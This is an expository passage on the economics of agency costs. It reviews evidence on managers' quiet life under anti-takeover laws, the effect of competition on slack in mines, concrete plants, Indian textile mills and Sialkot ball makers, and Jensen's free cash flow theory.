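Total firm size did not clearly change on any of four measures, and neither did capital spending in existing plants. Under Baumol's and Marris's theories, managers would have expanded their firms. Instead, they kept old plants and opened fewer new ones, which fits a desire for a quiet life. Higher wages also fit, if managers raised them to avoid conflict with workers. The growth in well-paid office staff was the only active empire-building that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, and it fits Williamson's theory better than the quiet life.

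They also considered a more favorable explanation, that workers who feel secure invest more in skills specific to their firm. In that case productivity should have recovered after a disruption, but it was lowest two years or more after the law.

Some of these results are weaker than others. The fall in return on capital shrank from 0.8 to 0.2 points when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed large and small plants to have different trends. The rise in production wages lost statistical significance when they compared only firms whose states passed a law at some point. The decline in plant openings is less certain because openings were 1.7 points above their usual rate in the year before a law, when a clean experiment should show no gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan interpret this gap only as a sign that the decline had not begun before the law.

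### Protected managers in competitive industries

A quiet life should be harder to afford where rivals are pressing. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested this with the same 30 laws and the accounts of 10,960 companies. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. Four equal firms give an index of 0.25, and a hundred equal firms give 0.01. The effect of a law could then vary with the index *H*:

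effect on profitability = *b*₁ + *b*₃*H*.

Operating profit averaged 7.4 percent of assets and fell by 0.6 percentage points under the laws. The fall was 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth. When newspapers first reported the laws, firms in concentrated industries lost 0.54 percent of their stock market value, while the loss elsewhere was small and statistically insignificant.

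Giroud and Mueller tested whether managers had only made profits look lower through accounting, and found no change in the usual signs of this. Profits also barely moved when a law passed late in the financial year, as one would expect if the decline came from how managers ran the business.

Wages, overhead and the cost of inputs rose, but only in concentrated industries. Acquisitions and asset growth did not change. Giroud and Mueller suggest that protected managers stopped haggling with suppliers, unions and departments that wanted bigger overhead budgets. If they are right, the two kinds of agency failure are connected, because a chief executive who wants peace lets the parts of his organization pursue their own goals. The head of the pump company did something similar when he accepted $6 million from each division.

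### Buying safety

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, agree that some protected managers sought a quiet life but find that others became more active. After a takeover law passed, the volatility of protected firms' share prices fell by about 5 percent and their cash holdings rose by 13 percent. These changes could come from managers doing less. But the firms also made 27 percent more acquisitions, and two-thirds of the additional ones took them into new industries. The laws obstructed hostile bids for these firms, not acquisitions by them. Investors disliked the deals, and the buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.2 percent relative to the market on announcement.

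Gormley and Matsa looked at which firms were buying other companies, because empire-builders with free cash flow would do so too. The increase in acquisitions came from firms with above-average debt and below-average cash flow, which had little money for empire-building but a higher risk of failure. It was also strongest where managers owned more stock and where the chief executive was under 55, with much of his career ahead of him. Managers who made more acquisitions were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

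In Jensen and Meckling's account of debt, an owner who has borrowed heavily gambles with the lenders' money. The managers Gormley and Matsa studied avoided risk instead, which makes sense because a hired manager loses his job if the firm goes bankrupt. Debt and share ownership, the usual remedies for slack, seem to discourage a quiet life, since profitability fell mainly at firms with little of either, but they can also make a nervous manager more cautious.

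The three studies disagree about acquisitions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected firms bought fewer plants, and Giroud and Mueller found no change in acquisitions. Gormley and Matsa blame the earlier studies' methods. Those studies controlled for group averages of the outcome, which can bias the estimates, and for things that the laws may themselves have changed. If Gormley and Matsa are right, the same faults weaken the earlier evidence for the quiet life.

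### What else protected managers

All three studies assume that managers were exposed to takeovers before a business combination law and protected afterward. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, show that this was often untrue. Massachusetts passed its business combination law in July 1989, but it had a very strict takeover law from 1976 until 1982, when the US Supreme Court struck down a similar law in *Edgar v. MITE*. The state passed another kind of takeover law in 1987. Managers of Massachusetts companies were therefore very well protected for nearly half of the supposedly unprotected years.

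Massachusetts was typical, as 38 states had these earlier laws. Of the 36 states that passed business combination laws, only Delaware and Texas had no other takeover law alongside them. Many firms also had their own takeover defenses. Court rulings changed the legal position again, and no federal appeals court upheld a business combination law until 1989.

Some companies also had a say in whether these laws covered them. In July 1987 the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced that it planned to buy a stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington State had passed a business combination law. This law was as much Boeing's choice as a defense adopted by its own board. At least 158 firms opted out of their state's law.

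Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests of how business combination laws affected seven outcomes from company accounts. With the usual method, all seven effects were statistically significant. The researchers then added the other laws, the court rulings and a separate term for the firms that had lobbied, and the effects on profitability, capital spending, growth in plant and equipment, and cash lost significance. Among firms that already had their own defenses, none of the seven effects was significant. An earlier finding that protected firms produced fewer patents also disappeared, except among the few firms that had lobbied for the laws.

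They then ran simulations in which business combination laws had no effect. When only the pre-1982 laws mattered, the usual test still falsely showed an effect of business combination laws more than half the time, and on average the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

This is strong evidence against taking the original estimates at face value, but it does not directly overturn Bertrand and Mullainathan's results, because Karpoff and Wittry did not have the census records they needed to test plant openings and closures. They also found that laws authorizing poison pills were often associated with worse performance, and they do not conclude that takeover protection is harmless. A poison pill lets all shareholders except a hostile bidder acquire new stock on favorable terms, which dilutes the bidder's stake and makes the takeover prohibitively expensive.

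Many legal scholars go further, as Baker (2025) explains in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. They argue that a board can adopt a poison pill within a day, so even a firm without one has a "shadow pill" in reserve. Delaware's highest court approved pills in 1985, three years before the state's business combination law, so on this view the law added almost nothing. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so other protection can still matter.

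Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures don't fit the legal argument well. If Delaware's law was redundant, leaving out Delaware companies should have made the estimated effects larger, but the estimates for plant closures and productivity stayed the same. Either Delaware's law had some force, or something other than the laws produced the effects in both Delaware companies and the rest.

### One experiment, 114 outcomes

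Other researchers used the laws to study debt, innovation, pay, workplace safety and much else. Even if each study is careful, chance findings accumulate across them. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes that a law did not affect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) simulated researchers testing each of 293 financial variables for an effect of a law that changed only ten of them. The simulated researchers found all ten real effects and about 25 false ones. Heath and colleagues also examined published studies of business combination laws, which had reported significant effects on 73 of 114 outcomes. After they corrected for the number of tests, 28 effects remained significant, or 27 when they ordered the tests differently.

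The order matters because the correction sets a higher bar for later findings. As a rule of thumb, Heath and colleagues suggest that an estimate should be at least 2.5 times its standard error when the same experiment has already produced five findings, and 3 times when it has produced twenty. Bertrand and Mullainathan were among the first to use the laws, so the higher bar does not strictly apply to them, but it is still a useful check on the figures in the table above. The results for plant openings and closures meet it easily, office wages are borderline, and production wages, productivity and return on capital fall short.

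Chance alone can't explain the literature, however. If the laws had changed nothing and researchers had reported every test, about 6 of the 114 outcomes would have appeared significant, but 73 did. Some effects may be real, but researchers may also have left insignificant results unpublished, or the studies may share a flaw.

### Laws that arrived at different times

Baker looked for a shared flaw in the standard method, which compares firms under a new law with all other firms, including those that came under a law earlier. This can mislead if a law's effects grow over time. Suppose a law lowers profitability by 1 point in its first year, 2 in its second and 3 in its third. State A passes the law in 1987 and state B in 1989. Between 1988 and 1989, profitability falls by 1 point in both states, so comparing the two would show no effect from B's law. With other timings, the same problem can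 exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Bertrand and Mullainathan's method includes such comparisons, and the effects they report grow over time.

Baker re-examined Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes using newer methods that avoid these comparisons, and found little evidence that the laws had any material effect. Even with the older method, the gap between protected and unprotected firms often opened at the wrong time for the law to have caused it. Correcting a known error in the company data, which list only a firm's latest state of incorporation, made little difference. *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (2025), a later version of his working paper, reaches the same conclusion.

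Baker's results also weaken one of the earlier criticisms. Karpoff and Wittry's extra controls made several effects insignificant, but Baker shows that the estimates with and without those controls do not differ significantly. For profitability, the estimated fall shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8, but both figures are so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance.

Other recent studies examine whether the average effect hides opposite effects in different firms. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, propose that for many firms the "bonding" benefits of protection outweigh the costs of a quiet life. Bonding means commitments between a firm and its business partners. For example, a supplier may invest more in serving a customer that is unlikely to change hands. In a survey of takeover defenses, Karpoff and Wittry report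 that costs and benefits differ between firms and over a single firm's life. Cremers, Sepe and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, use poison pill laws as their experiment instead. States also passed these laws at different times, so tests using them need the same care about timing.

### Which findings survive

We can conclude almost nothing from the current evidence on debt and cash, because the studies contradict each other. An early study found that protected firms reduced their debt, but in Karpoff and Wittry's published figures, which Baker reproduces, debt rose. Gormley and Matsa found that protected firms held more cash, while Karpoff and Wittry's basic test found that they held less. The fall in profitability is also doubtful, because it depends on which controls researchers include. Gormley and Matsa report that their acquisition results hold up when they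 control for other laws and court rulings and leave out the firms that lobbied. Nobody in this debate has yet tested those results with the newer methods.

Plant openings and closures remain the best evidence for the quiet life. The estimates are large relative to their uncertainty, but they come from a single study whose design has the timing problem that Baker describes. More studies support the finding of higher overhead. Bertrand and Mullainathan found more and better-paid office staff, Giroud and Mueller found higher overhead in concentrated industries, and Karpoff and Wittry's estimate of overhead stayed significant after all their controls. But all three used the same laws and overlapping sets of companies, so they may share errors, and Baker found little reliable effect on overhead.

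This evidence gives little support to Baumol's and Marris's theories, because no study found that protected firms as a whole grew faster. But if the laws barely changed the threat of takeover, as the legal scholars believe, managers had no reason to change their behavior, whatever their goals. In that case, Baker's results would be evidence that the laws were weak, but wouldn't measure how faithfully managers served their shareholders.

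Even a conclusive result on overhead would not show whose wishes the spending served. The accounts would show the same increase whether the chief executive enjoyed having a large staff or gave in to every department that asked for more people.

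## Whether competition removes slack: plant records and factory experiments

Giroud and Mueller found that anti-takeover laws reduced profits mainly where firms had few rivals, which suggests that competition can restrain managers when shareholders cannot. Some economists go further and argue that large agency costs cannot last in a competitive market because wasteful firms go out of business.

### The selection argument

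Armen Alchian (1950) argued that markets reward firms for making profits, whatever the reasons behind their decisions. Managers may copy their neighbors, follow habits or guess. Firms that happen to keep costs low make money and expand, while the others run out of cash. Milton Friedman (1953) concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized profit, since firms that fall far short do not survive. George Stigler (1958) used the idea to find the most efficient size of plant in an industry by looking at which sizes were gaining market share.

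The argument depends on efficient firms being able to expand. Suppose one firm makes a pump for $80, its rivals make it for $95, and the price is $100. The rivals survive unless the efficient firm expands enough to push the price below $95. It may not expand if its owner has no time to run a second factory and doesn't trust anyone else to do it. Even if the price falls, a rival that has already built its factory will keep it open as long as sales cover wages and materials, possibly for decades. As Jensen and Meckling noted, selection also cannot remove slack that every firm in the industry shares.

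### X-inefficiency and Stigler's reply

Harvey Leibenstein (1966) thought slack was common and large. Economists had mostly studied a different loss from monopoly, which arises because high prices lead customers to buy too little. One well-known estimate put this loss at about 0.1 percent of American national income. Leibenstein proposed that firms under little pressure also produce at higher cost than their technology and inputs require, which he called *X-inefficiency*. This waste can exceed the loss from high prices because it affects every unit the firm still makes. If a monopolist sells 10 fewer units, each worth $1 more to customers than it costs to make, the loss is $10. If the monopolist also lets costs rise by $1 on the 90 units it still sells, it wastes another $90.

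Leibenstein's examples included two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. New managers at the less productive refinery then began to close the gap with the same workforce. Leibenstein explained that employment contracts leave much of a person's effort unspecified, and people try harder under pressure.

Stigler replied in 1976 that this apparent waste reflects a failure to measure all the inputs and outputs of production. In his view, a worker who takes things easy is producing leisure, which output statistics leave out. A refinery with a better manager is using more managerial skill, an input that its accounts do not list.

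Stigler's reply is a useful warning about plant comparisons, but it cannot rule out agency costs. Workers may value the leisure they take on the job, but it is still a loss to the owners. The reply also becomes untestable if an economist can always name another unmeasured input.

A stronger objection from Stigler's side was that a monopolist should have no less incentive to cut costs, since a dollar saved is a dollar of profit with or without rivals (Backus 2020, *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*). Later models address this by separating the owner, who wants the profit, from the manager, who has to cut the costs.

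### Why theory gives no single answer

Oliver Hart (1983) assumed that an industry contains some firms run by their owners and others by hired managers, and that costs rise and fall for all of them together. Suppose a hired manager makes 100 units and must report a profit of 100. In an ordinary year the price is 10 and the unit cost is 9, so he just meets the target. In a good year the unit cost falls to 7. He could now report 300, but his shareholders cannot see the cost, so he reports 100 and uses up the other 200 in slack. If there are owner-run rivals, they produce more when the cost falls, which lowers the price to, say, 8.5. The manager's firm can then earn at most 150, which leaves only 50 for slack.

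The manager in Hart's model gets no benefit from income above the minimum, so his owners cannot motivate him by offering more. David Scharfstein (1988) showed that if managers do value extra income, more owner-run rivals can increase slack instead of reducing it. Falling prices can weaken the incentive in a pay contract. For example, a manager who keeps a fixed share of revenue has less reason to produce an extra unit when that unit sells for less.

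Klaus Schmidt (1997) added the danger of liquidation. Competition makes it more likely that a high-cost firm will close, so the manager has a reason to cut costs even without a bonus. But competition also reduces profits, and owners may then gain less from lower costs and be less willing to pay for the manager's effort.

To see how these effects combine, suppose a manager can save $1 per unit but would need $60,000 to make up for the trouble. His job is worth $300,000 to him, so each percentage point by which he lowers the risk of closure is worth $3,000. Competition reduces the firm's sales from 50,000 units to 40,000 and then 20,000. (The example leaves aside what the owner loses if the firm closes.)

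| Competition | Owner's gain from lower costs | Risk of closure that effort removes | Bonus the manager still needs | Owner pays for effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $50,000 | 0 points | $60,000 | No |
| Moderate | $40,000 | 10 points | $30,000 | Yes |
| Fierce | $20,000 | 12 points | $24,000 | No |

In this example, some competition removes slack, but more competition brings it back. We need evidence to tell which effect is stronger in a real industry.

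### Iron ore mines under threat

The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had almost no outside competition for nearly a century because high transport costs protected them, as Schmitz (2005) explains in *What Determines Productivity?*. By one estimate from 1994, shipping a ton of ore from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe, where it sold for $38.03, and $24.35 to Chicago. Brazilian producers would send ore to Chicago only if the price there exceeded $55.88 ($38.03 + $24.35 − $6.50). The local mines could therefore charge almost 50% more than the European price before they attracted a foreign competitor.

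In the early 1980s, steel production in Europe and North America collapsed and the European price of ore fell. In Chicago, Brazilian pellets (a processed form of ore) would have cost over 20 percent more than local ones in 1978, but over 20 percent less a few years later. The mines had no influence over this change, so Schmitz could treat it as an experiment.

Output per hour barely grew in the 1970s but then doubled within a few years in both the United States and Canada. In Minnesota's pellet mines it was 121.5 percent higher in 1987 than in 1980. Improvement within individual mines accounted for 77 percent of this increase and the closure of weak mines for only 6 percent. From 1990 onward, by which time one of the two closed mines had reopened, improvement within mines accounted for more than 90 percent. Schmitz also found that new technology, changes in scale and a more skilled workforce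 contributed little.

He attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules. Before the crisis, the rules barred machine operators from doing simple repairs on their own machines. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job classifications, and each worker could do only the repairs assigned to his classification. At Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, repair staff worked more than half of all hours before the crisis and about 28 percent afterward. Managers there estimated that the mine needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to maintain their own machines.

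These rules are a good test of Stigler's leisure argument. An operator waiting for a repair worker gets some free time, but his machine is idle too, and the mine's furnaces keep burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Schmitz therefore rejects the idea that workers were simply taking part of their pay as leisure. With fewer restrictions, the mines could have produced more from the same equipment and shared the proceeds.

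Schmitz suggests two reasons why they did not. Repair workers, other workers and local managers may have disagreed about how to divide the money. They may also have doubted that the others would keep their promises, as Miller's piece-rate workers did, or feared that local towns would take the gains through taxes. If so, the waste came from a divided organization, since every group could have gained from ending it. Greenwood and Weiss (2018), in *Mining Surplus*, later formally modeled the link between competition and productivity in these mines, where firms and unions had shared the profits.

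Competition among the local mines had not reduced slack, because they all shared it. A steel company that opened a new mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s had to accept essentially the same union contract and the same taxes as the existing mines.

New owners could also change the rules, even in an industry that was not in crisis. Those at Robe River, an Australian mine, abolished restrictive practices in July 1986 over the objections of the union and the regional government. Output per hour tripled in the next five years. Part of this account comes from the mine's new general manager, who had reason to present the change as a success, but Schmitz's production figures agree with it.

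The Great Lakes mines are strong evidence that a threat to an industry's existence can remove a lot of slack. They are weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary competition, in which most firms expect to survive. Schmitz points out that American railroads faced more competition after deregulation in the 1980s but loosened their work rules very little.

### Concrete plants

Productivity differs greatly between plants even in ordinary times. Chad Syverson found that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Some of this gap may be slack, but it also includes differences in technology, skill and luck, as well as errors in the data.

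Syverson (2004) also studied ready-mix concrete, which hardens in the truck and so has to come from a nearby plant, creating hundreds of separate local markets to compare. In markets with stronger competition, productivity differed less between plants. Syverson explained this with a model of selection, in which weak plants close sooner in crowded markets. He acknowledged that competition might also reduce slack but did not try to measure the two effects separately.

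Backus used about 7,400 census records of plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992. He measured output in cubic yards rather than revenue, because a monopolist's high prices would have made its plants look more productive. A very productive plant may also discourage rivals from opening nearby, which would make competition look less useful than it is. To allow for this, he compared markets using only the part of competition that local demand, measured by building permits and road spending, could explain.

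Plants in markets with greater competition (by one standard deviation) produced about 4 percent more from the same inputs. Backus divided this difference into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Contribution to output |
|---|---|
| Higher productivity within plants | 3.39% |
| Closure of weak plants | 0.34% |
| Larger market share for productive plants | 0.25% |
| Total | 3.98% |

The division relies on a model of plant closure that assumes owners cannot influence future changes in their plants' productivity. This is a strong assumption, since investment in better methods would violate it, so Backus added a test that does not depend on it. In that test, the top tenth of the productivity range shifted upward by about as much as the bottom tenth. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, it would have raised the bottom of the range and left the top unchanged.

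Markets do still select among plants. About a third of the plants disappeared between one five-yearly census and the next, and earlier research had found that unproductive plants close more often. But Backus found that tougher competition did not make this selection noticeably stricter. His evidence comes almost entirely from comparing different places, because competition changed too little over time within each market to give a precise estimate.

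Backus could not show directly that the plants in competitive markets had less slack. Those plants specialized more in concrete and used more hours of management and other nonproduction work per hour of production work. He suggests that owners and managers may find it easier to judge who is working well when they can observe competitors. That fits Holmström's view that rivalry is useful for the information it provides, but the greater specialization could also explain part of the productivity gain.

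Recent research on trade has had mixed results, as we would expect from Schmidt's model. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that Chinese competition led European firms to upgrade their technology, while Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced patenting and research spending at American firms. Both studies concern innovation more than slack. Chen and Steinwender (2021) address slack more directly. They found that among Spanish manufacturers, the gains from import competition came from initially unproductive family-managed firms.

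### Management practices and the Indian mills

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) tried to measure one of the inputs that Stigler said the accounts omit. Their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm tracks its output and what it does about poor performers. The interviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5 without the managers' knowledge. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable, and low scores were more common where competition was weak or where a family had handed the firm to the eldest son.

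Later surveys extended the scoring to other countries. In a policy brief, the International Growth Centre (2011) ranks 19 countries by average score, with the United States first and India last. None of this shows that the practices cause good results, since a successful firm may have more money to spend on good management.

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested for cause and effect by giving free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants between 2008 and 2011. The trial covered 17 firms with about 300 employees each. Consultants examined every plant and recommended changes, but only the treatment plants then received four months of help making them. The consultants introduced practices such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined jobs.

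Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and that annual profits rose by about $325,000. Similar consulting would normally have cost about $250,000, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not already adopted these practices mainly because they lacked information. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, the owners had not heard of some of the practices and doubted that others would be profitable.

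Competition had not driven the badly managed mills out of business either, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to limits on managers' time. Owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family make important decisions, partly because they feared theft, so even a well-run mill could not grow beyond what the family could supervise. Agency costs thus protected inefficient firms by keeping better-run rivals too small to take their customers.

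Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to the mills nine years after the trial began. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still clearly better managed than the control plants. Managers most often blamed the dropped practices on staff turnover and the directors' lack of time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. The practices spread more slowly and less completely than the selection argument assumes, even though they were profitable and competitors could in principle have copied them.

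### The soccer balls of Sialkot

A lack of information can result from a conflict of interest, as an experiment in Sialkot, Pakistan, showed. The city's manufacturers make 30 million soccer balls a year. Most balls have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. For the experiment, reported in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2015), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a new die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It reduces material costs per pentagon by about 7 percent and total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where the average profit margin is 8 percent.

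In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked the others why, the most common answer was that their workers resisted it.

More than 90 percent of firms in Sialkot paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. Suppose a cutter earns $10 a day, and a new die costs him $1 a day in lost piecework but saves his employer $4. The employer could pay him an extra $2 a day and both would gain. If the employer leaves the piece rate as it is, the cutter is better off saying that the die does not work well. One large firm that bought 40 of the dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus instead of a piece rate.

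In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded every firm of the die's benefits. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, for showing the owner that they could use the new technique. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the offer had adopted it, and none of the 13 without it had.

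So few firms took part that the result could have been due to chance. Atkin and colleagues therefore checked the nearly 26 million ways they could have assigned the firms to the two groups, and none would have produced a larger effect after six months. The result was somewhat weaker with a stricter definition of adoption, and a year later, when one of the other firms had adopted the die.

The die saved a typical firm about $413 a month, so most firms would have recovered the cost of switching quickly even without the payments. It is therefore unlikely that the payments worked just by covering part of that cost. Atkin and colleagues calculate that if owners had understood the benefits, rejecting the die would have made sense for most of them only at interest rates above 13 percent a month. The owners reported rates of 9 to 25 percent a year.

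An earlier invention supports the explanation based on incentives. In 1994, firms in Sialkot began using a die that cuts two pentagons at once, which lets piece-rate workers earn more. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 remembered no resistance from their cutters. These recollections were collected about twenty years later, but they concern the same kind of workers on the same pay system.

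The owners could have changed the pay themselves. When asked why they had not, some said workers would expect extra payments again, and others had not thought of it. Most cutters felt it was not their place to suggest changes in pay.

### Ignorance or conflicting interests

Explaining a better method can cure an owner's ignorance, but if his employees would lose by adopting it, the explanation will do little until their pay or prospects change. An owner's ignorance is also not an agency cost, because nobody is departing from his aims, so part of what Leibenstein called X-inefficiency lies outside agency theory.

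The experiments do not completely separate ignorance, the apparent problem in the Indian mills, from conflicting interests, the apparent problem in the Sialkot firms. Indian firms that received only the initial examination usually did not adopt the more complex practices the consultants recommended, so information alone was often not enough. In Sialkot, the researchers explained the incentive problem to the owners who received the offer, and this explanation may have helped along with the money.

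Conflicts of interest can also keep owners ignorant. Of the 22 Sialkot owners who answered a later question about it, ten had asked their head cutter whether to adopt the die, and most of them followed his advice. They relied on someone who would lose by giving them honest information. Atkin and colleagues suggest that similar conflicts may explain the lack of information that Bloom and colleagues found in India, although neither team tested this.

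Competition reduces ignorance by giving owners better firms to copy and compare themselves with. It reduces conflicts of interest only if employees have more to lose from their firm's failure than from a change in how they work. The iron miners had more to lose from failure when a quarter of Minnesota's mines were idle. The Sialkot cutters' firms sold almost everything they made in competitive export markets, but no firm was likely to close over 1 percent of its costs, so the cutters had more to lose from the change.

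## Overinvestment and diversification in company accounts and share prices

Competition puts little pressure on a company that earns far more than it needs. Its managers can spend badly for years without endangering it, so any restraint has to come from shareholders or lenders. Jensen's free cash flow theory concerns such companies, and researchers have tested it with published accounts and share prices.

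### Free cash flow

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers have reasons to keep it. Paying it out leaves them with fewer resources to control, and they may later have to ask investors for money, who will examine their plans before providing it. Executives' pay also tends to rise with sales, and companies often reward middle managers with promotions, so middle managers want the company to grow and create more senior posts.

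Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and has good projects that cost $40 million. Its free cash flow is $60 million. If the chief executive spends it all on an expansion worth only 80 cents per dollar spent, the shareholders lose $12 million a year. He could promise them a higher dividend, but he could later cut it. Jensen proposes that the company borrow money to buy back shares. If it borrows $500 million at 10 percent, it owes $50 million a year in interest, which leaves only $10 million to waste and reduces the yearly loss to $2 million. Lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment, so managers cannot easily break their promise to pay interest.

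Debt can also hurt a company. If the company's income falls to $80 million, only $30 million remains after interest, and it must raise outside money or give up some of its good projects. Jensen therefore expected debt to help mature companies most, especially those that need to shrink. Fast-growing companies have no spare cash and already have to persuade investors regularly. The theory still covers much of the economy, since mature companies that pay out cash dominate the stock market by value, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*.

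Jensen's first evidence came from share prices. When companies exchanged new debt for their own common stock, the stock's price rose by an average of 21.9 percent in two days. When they did the reverse, it fell by 9.9 percent. Debt lowers a company's taxes, which could explain part of this, but prices also rose in some exchanges that had no effect on taxes. Investors may instead have taken the new debt as a sign that managers expected high profits, in which case the price would have risen even if nobody had been wasting money.

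### Why Jensen chose oil

The oil industry was making a lot of money at a time when it needed to shrink. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, while interest rates and the cost of exploration went up. Existing wells were still very profitable, but drilling new ones often was not. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for 200 large companies in a business survey.

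The oil companies kept exploring anyway. Estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, for example, and Exxon bought the office equipment maker Vydec. Jensen counts these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he attributes part of the failure to bad luck.

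Jensen cites a study covering 1975 to 1981 in which oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced plans for more exploration and rise when they announced plans for less. In other industries, investors welcomed higher spending. Shareholders therefore doubted the exploration before anyone knew how it would turn out. This is evidence that managers were not doing what shareholders wanted, but it doesn't show whether they invested because they liked growth or because they honestly, but too optimistically, expected oil prices to keep rising.

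### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

A company that spends more when it has more cash may be using the money well. Investors know less than managers about a company's projects, so they may refuse to fund good ones or demand too high a price. Extra cash then lets the company carry out projects it should already have undertaken. This theory of costly outside finance and Jensen's theory both predict that spending will rise with cash, but they differ on whether the additional projects are worth their cost.

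Comparing the theories requires companies that receive money without any improvement in their prospects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for them among 110 companies that had won or lost awards in lawsuits. They excluded companies that had lost, small awards, companies with missing records, and cases in which the lawsuit might have affected the company's current business, for example by restraining a competitor. This left eleven companies, several of which had sued the telephone company AT&T over products they no longer made.

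The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was worth 22 percent of the company's assets. These companies had poor prospects. Their median Tobin's q, the ratio of market value to asset value, was 0.52. A q below 1 suggests that investors expect a dollar invested in the business to be worth less than a dollar. Managers serving shareholders should have paid out most of the money, even if outside finance was costly.

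| Use of the award | Prediction if outside finance is costly | Prediction if managers want to keep control | Median result, as a share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| More investment in plant and equipment | None | None or a little | 6% |
| Buying other businesses | Little or none | More | 101% |
| Higher dividends | Yes | No | 0% |
| Buying back shares | From all shareholders | From large outside shareholders | 29%, mostly from large shareholders |
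| More long-term debt | No | Possible | 15% |
| Higher pay for the top three executives | No | Yes | 16% |

(The medians do not add up to 100 percent because they come from different companies, some of which also borrowed.)

The most troubled companies bought businesses only outside their own industries. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. It got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years. Berkey Photo used some of its money to buy out its largest shareholder above the market price, shortly after that shareholder planned to raise its stake to 45 percent.

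A wish to keep control explains why the managers bought oil wells, bought out potential rivals for control, and paid themselves so much of the award. Overconfidence might also explain the oil wells, if the managers believed they could run them well, but it doesn't explain the buyouts or the pay. An observer who knew that the managers wanted to keep control could have predicted most of what these companies did, so the companies resemble single agents with the wrong goal more than divided organizations.

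Some of the evidence does fit the view that outside finance is costly. Several companies used their awards to close failing operations, which they may not have been able to afford before. UNC Resources, for example, spent the equivalent of more than half its award on cleaning up its uranium and mining sites. Jamesbury began building a new plant, and its market value rose by more than the award.

Blanchard and colleagues also estimated how much value the companies lost by investing in their businesses instead of earning 10 percent in an account with similar risk. After three years, the median company was $31 million worse off by their main measure. The loss was $20 million by another measure and close to zero by a third, so this result is less reliable than the record of how managers used the money. We also cannot infer how common such behavior is from eleven companies, most of them in poor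 condition.

Three of the companies made no significant acquisitions after the award, and all merged with other firms within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that large cash holdings attract buyers who want to spend the money themselves. If so, the threat of takeover can encourage managers to waste money, because a company that has spent its cash is less attractive to a buyer.

### When the price of oil collapsed

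In 1986 the oil industry, which Jensen had studied, lost much of its income. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon to Slash Spending; Oil Prices Blamed* (1986), the price of oil had roughly halved in five months, and Exxon was cutting planned spending in "all segments" of its business. Some companies that depended on oil also owned chemical plants or other businesses whose prospects had little to do with the oil price. If each business invested according to its own prospects, these units should have kept investing much as before.

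Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied 39 such units in 26 companies. The units cut their investment significantly compared with the median for their industries. The average cut was about 1.5 percent of a unit's sales, and the cuts came mainly in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. Lamont interpreted this to mean that oil companies had supported weak businesses while they had plenty of cash and stopped when it ran short.

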